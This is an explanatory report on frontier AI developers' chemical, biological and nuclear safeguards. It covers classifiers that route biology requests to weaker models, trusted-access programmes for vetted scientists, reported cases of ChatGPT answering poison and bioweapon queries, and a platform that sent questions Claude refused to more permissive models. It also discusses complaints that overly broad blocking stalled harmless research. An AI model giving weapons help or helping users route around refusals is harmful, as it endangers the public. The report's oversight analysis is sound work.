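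After the split, biologists had to wait for access to the less restricted version. In June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to join a trusted access programme within weeks. US export controls then cut off all access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations after the government approved. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the first participants had joined the Life Sciences Verification Program, which the company had set up with the US government. At that point, only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

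By November, life scientists could apply for its successor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Vetted biologists get a version with safeguards that Anthropic designed for professional research and development, and its restrictions in other areas remain.

Handing a request to a weaker model protects the public only if that model is weaker in the relevant capabilities. Anthropic's November results show how quickly the difference can shrink. On a test of designing proteins that attach to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. Opus 5.5, from the company's less capable line, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, above the 79.1% scored by Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted users just two months earlier.

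The test measures a skill useful in medicine, not the ability to make a weapon, and Anthropic still sends Fable's biology requests to the older Opus 5. Even so, the company will have to keep choosing between an outdated fallback and one with abilities it recently considered too risky for the public. It could also put stronger safeguards on the fallback, but that would bring back the complaints.

### Two rounds of loosening

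Users soon complained that Fable blocked too many requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) described the excessive blocking as a running joke and reported that harmless requests had stopped some sessions mid-task.

On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. The company had blocked so much at first because it did not want to delay Fable's release for other purposes by the weeks or months needed to perfect the classifier. It knew biologists would be frustrated, but considered this better than risking a catastrophe.

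To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block. It described harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. People could now ask Fable about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and health workers could get more help with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

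The 85% reduction suggests that the original block was broad. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. If it does, most of the requests Fable had blocked were ones the company now considers safe. The announcement has no matching figure for dangerous requests that got through before and after the change, so the 85% measures an improvement in convenience and doesn't show whether safety improved or worsened.

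Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2, introduced in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 and about 55% fewer requests overall. Anthropic again wanted to block fewer harmless requests, and said the safeguards were as robust as before. Together, the two changes would reduce every 100 biology blocks at launch to about 15 in August and 9 in November. This estimate is rough because the two tests compared different models and people may have stopped asking questions they expected Fable to block.

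Even after both changes, Fable's classifiers still block most biological research by the public. Anthropic loosened them, but not because it thought the model was less dangerous. In August it wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious person significant help, including abilities "they could not find anywhere else". When it released the more capable 5.1 models in September, it kept the same restrictions on research because its tests had placed those models below the next risk tier.

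### OpenAI's version for biologists

OpenAI also offers approved scientists a less restricted model, GPT-Rosalind, but developed it differently. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company made the June version by training GPT-5.5 further. GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October, is GPT-6 Astra with no extra training but different limits on what it will answer and who can use it.

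GPT-Rosalind-6 refuses far less often than GPT-6 Astra, but more often than its predecessor, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it refused 9.4% of questions on the test of tacit knowledge, compared with 1.8% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI says that the new model still refuses to help make biological weapons. Despite the extra refusals, it improved greatly at ordinary research, with a success rate of 61.3% on tasks contributed by working scientists, compared with 44.0% for the older version.

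To get access, an organisation must show a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model and proper internal controls. OpenAI also verifies the identity of non-governmental applicants and checks their compliance with its rules. Government bodies apply separately and may use the model only for approved work in biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. Each customer must limit access to authorised staff. A qualified person must review the model's answers before anyone uses them for an experiment, a publication or another important decision.

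Neither a paid ChatGPT plan nor membership of a workspace with access is enough to let someone use GPT-Rosalind, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), and in October it began sponsoring access for some academic laboratories. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes an intermediate option for vetted organisations that want to use the company's ordinary models for biological work.

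| Model | Who can use it | What happens to biological research requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anyone | Classifiers send most of them to a weaker model |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | The model answers under safeguards designed for professional research |
| GPT-6 Astra | Anyone | The model answers many and refuses some sensitive ones |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | Approved organisations | The model refuses fewer, but still refuses help with weapons |

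OpenAI's public models seem to restrict biology questions less than Fable does, which carries its own risk. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, SecureBio tested it with a mixture of safe and high-risk biology questions. It answered 99% of the safe ones but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models on this test refuse over 90%. A biologist would probably have found GPT-5.6 Sol much less frustrating than Fable was at launch, but someone who intended harm might also have found it easier to use.

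### Blocked scientists and imperfect vetting

Anthropic largely accepts the complaint that its blocks hinder science. In August, it wrote that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because so much of that work is dual-use. It cited live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the germ they want to protect against, and captopril, a blood pressure drug that came from research on snake venom. A filter that blocks work with dangerous organisms and poisons will therefore also block some of the research meant to protect people from them.

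Average scores understate this burden. On a test of scientific work with computers, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. That loss is small for science as a whole, but almost all of it falls on people in a few fields. A large drug company can apply for access and wait, but an independent researcher, or a small laboratory in a country the programme does not yet cover, may have to use the weaker model for months.

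The case for the blocks is that a classifier can use only the text of a request. Anthropic argues that skilled attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes. If a request to develop a vaccine can look the same as a request to develop a weapon, a better classifier will not always distinguish them. The developer then has to know who is asking, and trusted access provides that information.

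But a vetting programme could still approve someone who intends harm. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, though he died before any trial. His laboratory was the sort of institution that a vetting programme approves. Aum Shinrikyo's lead biologist had a background in virology and might also have looked like a suitable user on paper.

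When OpenAI vets a company, it can confirm that the company exists and does real research, but it relies on the company to decide which employees may use the model and to notice if one of them misuses it. Trusted access also gives the most help to trained scientists, the group that worried most of the experts Transformer interviewed. These users have fewer safeguards on top of the model, so the model's own refusals matter more. In one SecureBio test, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none of the requests once its classifiers were off, which showed that developers cannot take those refusals for granted.

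Even imperfect vetting is useful. It identifies users and their employers, which gives investigators somewhere to begin if the developer also keeps records. That should discourage some people who would attempt misuse anonymously. Vetting also narrows the fullest access from many millions of people to a much smaller group that the developer can watch closely.

The two-version approach seems better than giving the full model to everyone or to nobody, but only if legitimate scientists can get approval. Anthropic's biologists waited about three months for a programme that was supposed to start within weeks. Companies could make the trade-off easier to judge by publishing how long approval takes, how many applicants they reject and how often they withdraw access. Each time they loosen their filters, they could also report how many dangerous test requests the filters miss.

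Restricted access may protect the public for only a limited time. Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, which reproduces an article from May 2026, cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by three to seven months. If that continued, according to the article, anyone might be able to download a model as capable as the first GPT-Rosalind or Mythos by the end of the year. Users could remove the model's refusals and would not face classifiers or vetting. Governments and laboratories would have the few months before such a release to strengthen defences that do not depend on the model, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

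## What have users asked for, and did the safeguards hold?

Developers test their safeguards with requests that they or their contractors write. Two accounts published in 2026 described what real users had asked for. In one, journalists reported that ChatGPT had answered some people who asked about poisons and biological weapons. In the other, Anthropic described scientists who used Claude for research that might also help someone make a weapon.

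### The ChatGPT conversations

The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons after OpenAI improved the chatbot's abilities in the summer of 2025. Users sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) states that the newspaper's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other leading AI companies, policy advisers, and researchers who study biological weapons. The newspaper published its investigation on 25 July, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026).

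OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. A poisoning that kills one person is far below the thousands of deaths that OpenAI's framework defines as severe harm, so the total is a poor measure of how many people wanted a weapon that could kill on a large scale.

ChatGPT gave some of these users step-by-step guides, which employees said a high school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that the experts had judged some of them "deadly accurate". The public has only this second-hand account, and nobody can publish the answers for others to check. Pearl adds that the newspaper did not fully explain how OpenAI detected the conversations, though it strongly implied that they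 came from real users, not testers.

If the account is right, ChatGPT's answers broke OpenAI's own rules. In June 2025, OpenAI said it would give the public only general explanations of dual-use biology and leave out the detail a novice would need. The OpenAI staff member who called for "near perfection" also told Axios that human monitors would have to catch whatever the automated systems missed, quickly enough to prevent harm. OpenAI found and banned these users, but some had already received answers.

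OpenAI may have been reluctant to refuse more requests for commercial and medical reasons. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because that would block health researchers. The Decoder notes that employees kept finding troubling answers after GPT-5's release, yet OpenAI reportedly lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. By contrast, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, the restrictions on Anthropic's Claude hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak.

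OpenAI told the Journal that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. The bans support the last claim, but only for the users OpenAI caught.

### Could they have found it in a book?

Pearl thought that reliable books were probably still more dangerous than AI models. He cited a report that members of the militant group Boko Haram had asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for an attack, and said that a good book on off-road riding would probably have helped them too. After scientists told the New York Times that chatbots had given them advice on making biological weapons, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic similarly argued in April 2026 that such answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice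 on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, was also sceptical and compared viruses to complex machines, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

People can't use everything they can find, which is the usual reply to the defence that models only repeat public information. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* says the published literature has so much jargon that most outsiders cannot understand it. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center consider lower barriers the most immediate risk, because language models can help users search that literature, reason through procedures and fix problems. OpenAI itself wrote in 2025 that detailed instructions and laboratory troubleshooting "can be risky in the wrong hands", which fits poorly with that defence of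 its own models.

The sceptics' argument is stronger for a simple poison than for a long biological project, where a user would need many pieces of advice and would have to correct mistakes. The experts' verdict on the ChatGPT conversations does not settle whether the sceptics are right, because a passage copied from a textbook could also be accurate and dangerous.

### Should the company have told the police?

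OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report the users to the authorities, and US law generally did not require it to. The company told the Journal that it reports conversations when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) explains how the company decides whether to ban a user or notify the police. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account, and trained staff read the flagged material in context. They can ban the user, and they pass a small number of cases to investigators, who assess the risk against set criteria. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

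A case unrelated to CBRN weapons had already exposed a weakness in this approach. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to police allegations reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned the suspect's account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that staff had considered telling the police but had found no credible and imminent planning. O'Leary added that OpenAI had since made its reporting criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user might never mention a target, a method and a time, and that it would have reported the account under the new criteria. OpenAI also discovered that the suspect had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

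"Imminent" is an even worse fit for biological weapons. An attacker might use the model for weeks or months before any attack was imminent, and the police would have the best chance of preventing one during that time. A rule for biology could give more weight to how serious and persistent the requests are, and less to how soon an attack might come.

But reporting everyone would also do harm. People ask about poisons because they write crime novels, study toxicology or worry about what a child has swallowed. If OpenAI reported 500 users and five of them meant harm, the police would investigate 495 people who didn't. Others might stop asking, or switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

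Not reporting users also carries risks. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025) allows the company to hand over user data in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but police can't request data about a user they don't know about. If a company bans a determined user without reporting them, that user may move to another company, which would not know about the earlier conversations. A company could reasonably refer only the few users who keep asking for weapons-related help after refusals, and send those cases to specialists who can judge the science.

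### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes five cases from biology. Anthropic believes no company had previously published evidence of how people might be misusing its products for biological weapons. It withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and countries. None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models.

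In the first case, in May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. They presented the work as civilian but planned to do it at a military research institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude refused a question, the platform could send the question to another company's model.

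Anthropic banned the accounts and warned other AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days. The platform's developer then built a version that sent biology questions to more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code. Claude also helped edit documents from the chikungunya project. The classifier had stopped the original request, but Anthropic had failed to keep these users away from Claude.

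In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. All the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic attributes this to its classifiers, which block this kind of work on stronger models, and estimates that Claude gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

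In the third case, someone used the much newer Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifiers let the request through because the applicants' stated aim was to weaken a virus, though Anthropic acknowledges that the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The request came from a reseller's account that more than a dozen unrelated customers shared.

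The last two cases involved the design of venoms and toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. Both researchers worked within state-supported programmes, and one told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain toxins and proteins vague in progress reports. The classifier mostly did not intervene because Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. Anthropic banned these users for connecting from countries where it does not offer Claude.

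### Working scientists and hidden purposes

Anthropic wrote of the people in these cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, but that such work at a military institution was concerning (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

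Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read Anthropic's account before its release, went further, describing the users as state-sponsored developers of biological weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* also stated as fact that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons, which Anthropic's evidence does not establish.

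Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. It described most as ordinary civilian science and only some as having notable dual-use potential, but Scripps News overstated the finding by presenting all of them as potentially concerning.

Telling vaccine research from weapons research is especially hard when the users are working scientists, who have laboratories, grants and sensible reasons for asking. Sometimes the scientists don't know the purpose of their own work. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

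Anthropic therefore looked for clues outside the questions, such as who employed the researchers and whether they hid their identities. These clues are also weak, because military institutes do defensive research too, and anyone in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude. Researchers might write vague progress reports to conceal a weapon or to protect an unpublished discovery. Several such clues together justify an investigation but fall well short of proof.

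### What a developer can see

A developer can see what users type, so it sometimes learns about research long before publication. The scientists in Anthropic's cases revealed experimental plans, draft grant applications and reports for their funders. Anthropic argues that AI companies will increasingly notice threats that governments miss. Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who also read the account in advance, told Volz that it provided real-world evidence of bad actors covertly using AI.

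But a developer cannot see what happens in the laboratory or what the same person asks another company's model. Resellers combine many customers in one account, which may hide a pattern that would stand out if each user had their own. Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the developer does not store their conversations. The platform in the chikungunya case used such a service to hide its content. A classifier could still block a dangerous request as it arrived, but investigators could not read earlier requests.

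Anthropic concludes from these cases that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological capabilities, and that it must also keep enough data to detect misuse. Vetting would probably have excluded these users because of where they worked, but would not have revealed what they intended.

### How often do the safeguards fail?

Neither account gives a failure rate, which would require knowing how many dangerous requests users made and how many the models answered. The Journal's "hundreds" refers to people who asked, only some of whom received detailed guides. The period is also unclear, since Pearl places the requests in the summer of 2025 and The Decoder describes them as continuing since then.

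The larger difficulty is that nobody can count misuse that went unnoticed. Suppose a company finds 300 dangerous conversations. It has missed about 33 if its monitoring catches 90% of all such conversations, and 700 if it catches only 30%. The count alone therefore doesn't show how well the monitoring works, and a company that improves its monitoring may appear to have a growing problem.

Anthropic chose its five cases because they were notable, and said they were not typical. Its 30-day search covered only activity it had already linked to certain state institutions, so the results cannot show how many novices or lone attackers used Claude, or how many scientists successfully hid their affiliations.

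The two accounts show what kinds of failure happen. If the Journal's sources are right, ChatGPT gave detailed help to some users whom OpenAI's rules were meant to stop. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the most alarming request, but its regional restrictions failed repeatedly, and users went ahead with research that its classifiers were not designed to block.

Companies could better estimate the rate of dangerous answers by having experts read a random sample of conversations that no filter had flagged. If the experts read 10,000 conversations about biology and found no dangerous answers, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 3 in 10,000. A million such conversations could still contain as many as 300 dangerous answers. The sample would also leave out customers whose data the company does not keep, and the experts could mistake a disguised weapons project for ordinary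 science.

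## Why are nuclear and radiological weapons handled differently?

Developers publish much more about biological weapons than about nuclear or radiological ones. One reason is that information alone helps an attacker less in building a nuclear bomb than in making a biological weapon. Another is that governments keep secret much of the knowledge a company would need to test its models.

### Materials and factories

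A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes industrial plants that are expensive, employ many skilled people and are hard to hide from inspectors, satellites and intelligence agencies. States guard the existing stocks closely. A virus can multiply from a tiny sample, but a bomb maker has to produce or steal every kilogram of material. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has obtained enough for a bomb.

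An American experiment in the 1960s suggests that knowledge was not the main obstacle even then. The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb using only public information. Within about three years they had a design that experts considered credible, though they never had to obtain the fissile material or build the device. A chatbot might make such work quicker or open it to less qualified people, but they would still lack the material.

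A state that already has reactors or enrichment plants has overcome the barrier that stops a terrorist, so engineering advice might save it significant time. In March 2025, Anthropic added a policy threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop CBRN weapons.

### Radiological devices

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The best-known kind, the dirty bomb, does this with ordinary explosives. Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources, so an attacker would not need a state's facilities. But an attack would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion or a pandemic, because contamination doesn't multiply as an infection does, and authorities can move people away from it.

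A 1987 accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia gives some idea of the scale of harm that dispersed radioactive material can cause. Scavengers took apart a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic, and people passed around its radioactive contents without knowing what they were. Four people died. The authorities screened more than 100,000 people, found contamination on about 250 and demolished several houses.

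A deliberate radiological attack could be worse, and decontaminating a city centre could be extremely expensive. If such an attack met OpenAI's definition of severe harm, it would more likely be through economic damage than thousands of deaths. A model is also less useful to an attacker here, because the idea is simple and the main difficulty is getting a strong enough radioactive source.

### Testing without the answers

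To grade a model's answers, a tester has to know the right ones. In biology, most of them are published in scientific journals or known to virologists who are free to share them, so SecureBio could write its tests. Many of the important answers about nuclear weapons, however, are classified.

American law restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, whoever produces it, unless the government has declassified it. In 1979, the government won a court order that stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although the writer had no access to secret documents. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the courts never settled how far the restriction reaches.

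A company therefore can't lawfully write a complete test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge by itself, because the answer key would contain secrets it has no right to hold. It could limit the test to questions with public answers, but a good score on those would not show whether the model could also work out the secret parts. Retired weapons designers could not supply the missing answers, since they remain bound to secrecy. Even officials who wanted to help could reveal a secret by telling the company which of the model's answers were correct.

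### From red-teaming to a classifier

Anthropic took the problem to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could misuse it. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

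After a year of such tests, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard. NNSA listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see, and they used it to build a classifier.

Checking the classifier was awkward because NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic instead used prompts it generated from examples that NNSA supplied, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, NNSA confirmed whether the results matched the expected labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

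### What 96% accuracy means

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts in preliminary testing and flagged no harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. The classifier's only mistakes were concerning prompts it missed, which made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is 0.73. If the test had exactly 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and about 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed 11 of the concerning ones.

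Nearly all real conversations are harmless, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be right almost every time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well Anthropic's classifier would work in practice. The 94.8% detection rate is more useful, but it comes from clear examples, and someone trying to build a weapon would have reason to disguise the request. The figures would also be too favourable if Anthropic had used the same prompts both to improve the classifier and to measure it.

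The test produced no false alarms, but it included only about 80 harmless prompts, so it is limited evidence that false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate were nearly 4%, a test of this size would still show none about one time in twenty. A classifier with that false-alarm rate would wrongly flag almost 40,000 of every million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

When Anthropic tried the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic, events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless.

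The classifier also flagged some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a fair test of whether it worked outside the laboratory, but the red-teamers used deliberately concerning prompts that a careful attacker would avoid. Anthropic said the classifier performed well on real traffic but gave no error rates for that traffic. While the classifier monitored only part of the traffic, it could not flag anything in the rest.

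### The partnership since 2025

Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. Its own partnership with NNSA ran into trouble in early 2026, for reasons largely unrelated to the classifier. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

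President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". An NNSA spokesperson told the Exchange Monitor that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, March 2026). The spokesperson did not say whether NNSA would continue testing Claude.

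The courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's label. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a judge in California found the label unlawful in August. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label in September, with one judge dissenting. Neither ruling settles the future of the nuclear work, because NNSA is part of the Energy Department, not the Pentagon.

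An undated Anthropic post about working with the department lists the classifier among "past projects", which may mean only that the two had finished building it. Anthropic could probably keep running the classifier without NNSA's help, since it built the system and has the list of warning signs. Finding out whether each new model knew more about nuclear weapons than the last would be much harder without that help, because it requires testers who are allowed to know the answers.

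### Which frameworks still cover these weapons

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Six of the frameworks covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Anthropic has since removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its main thresholds. The table gives Anthropic's policy as of July 2026 and the other companies' as of December 2025.

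| Developer | Treatment of nuclear and radiological weapons |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of a single CBRN threshold, for help to actors with low to medium resources |
| Microsoft | Part of a CBRN scale with four levels |
| Amazon | Part of a single CBRN threshold |
| xAI | Named among malicious uses |
| NVIDIA | Named as a potential risk, but the framework has no capability thresholds |
| OpenAI | A subject of research, with no threshold |
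| Meta | No threshold; the framework covers chemical and biological weapons |
| Anthropic | No threshold in the main policy; a separate compliance framework covers them |

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked all four kinds of weapon as one category. The April 2025 revision kept tracking biological and chemical weapons but made nuclear and radiological weapons a subject of research. These have no High or Critical level, so no test result would oblige the company to add safeguards or stop development. OpenAI also requires that it can measure any ability it tracks, which secrecy makes difficult for nuclear weapons. A company may therefore leave them out because it can't test for them, regardless of the danger.

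Until 2026, Anthropic's two weapons thresholds covered CBRN weapons in general. The company completely rewrote the policy in February and has revised it several times since. The current version has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, and it no longer has one for helping state programmes. The second change may matter more, since states are the actors most likely to have nuclear material.

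The policy does not explain why it no longer includes nuclear and radiological weapons. It says that Anthropic wants to focus on its highest-priority catastrophic risks and address legal requirements in separate documents. In its first Risk Report under the new policy, Anthropic likewise wrote that it was focusing on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Anthropic probably considered nuclear weapons a lower priority, but this is an inference.

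The policy mentions weapons development and energy as fields where automated research could upset the balance of power between states, but for now Anthropic tests that threshold only for research on AI itself.

Anthropic still addresses radiological and nuclear threats in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet California's law on frontier AI. The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces these threats, as well as chemical and biological ones. But Anthropic's main policy no longer includes nuclear weapons among the threats its Risk Reports must cover. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has detailed sections on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear or radiological ones.

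A framework that names all four weapon types may not offer much more protection than one that names fewer. A company with a single CBRN threshold can test mainly for biological risks, and a model would then reach the threshold because of what it knows about viruses. The resulting safeguards might also cover nuclear questions, but nobody would have learned whether the model was dangerous in that area.

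### How much do models help?

There is very little public evidence on nuclear and radiological uplift. When Amodei warned the Senate about nuclear dangers in 2023, he was reporting a suspicion rather than a test result. Anthropic's 2024 trial mixed tasks from across CBRN, and the trial that contributed to its decision to use ASL-3 safeguards covered only a biological weapon.

NNSA's tests are probably the most relevant. In its account of the partnership, Anthropic reports how well the classifier recognised worrying prompts, but not how much information about nuclear weapons Claude could provide or whether it could have helped anyone. The classifier results can't answer those questions, because a classifier can work perfectly on a model that has nothing dangerous to reveal.

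Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. She called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, which she thinks is possible, Anthropic's classifier has nothing to protect.

Three American weapons laboratories have built a prototype model trained on data that each laboratory keeps to itself. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia National Laboratories, who leads the project, said commercial models "often fall short" on questions relevant to NNSA's work because they lack this specialised data, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. He was explaining why the laboratories needed a better tool, though, and had not measured how much a commercial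 model could help a terrorist or a hostile state.

Khlaaf's argument is strong against the idea that a chatbot might recite a secret design, but weaker when a model reasons well, because the physicists at Livermore had no access to secrets and still produced a credible design. Models have become much better at physics and engineering since Anthropic announced the classifier. The classifier could also be useful when the model can't help much, because a person who keeps asking for help with a bomb may deserve attention whatever answers they get.

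NNSA could settle part of this dispute without publishing any questions or answers. For each major model, it could say whether its testers had learned anything from the model that they could not have found in public sources. But hostile states would learn from a "yes" which models were worth stealing, so the government might prefer to say nothing.

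## Have the promises been kept, or rewritten?

The American government keeps secret most of what it has learned about AI models and nuclear weapons. The companies' promises are easier to check because the companies publish them, and Anthropic also publishes earlier versions of its promises.

A company can keep a promise, fail to keep it, or change it before any model triggers it. If it changes the promise early, it hasn't broken it, but the original wording never constrains the company. Sometimes outsiders cannot judge what happened because the promise is too loose or the facts are too unclear. The table sorts the main cases.

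| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Anthropic applies ASL-3 to a model it cannot clear, May 2025 | Kept |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Kept |
| Anthropic's testing rules in its policy's first year | Missed |
| xAI's deadline for its safety framework | Missed |
| Anthropic's security standard for insiders, May 2025 | Changed before it applied |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Changed before it applied |
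| Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, May 2026 | Changed before it applied |
| OpenAI's reported lowering of GPT-5's risk rating, autumn 2025 | Too vague to judge |
| Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Too vague to judge |

Changing a promise early is not necessarily wrong, since a company may learn that it promised something unwise. But a promise about future models gives less assurance if the company can rewrite it as it gets closer to building them.

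### Anthropic's first year

Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, according to its public log (Anthropic, 2026), and another in July. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four lapses.

Anthropic finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It also replaced some of the tasks the policy named for testing how well a model works on its own, although the policy arguably required an amendment first. Some tests left out basic ways of getting better answers from a model, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, Anthropic did not design its tests to provide the safety margin the policy required, a sixfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms.

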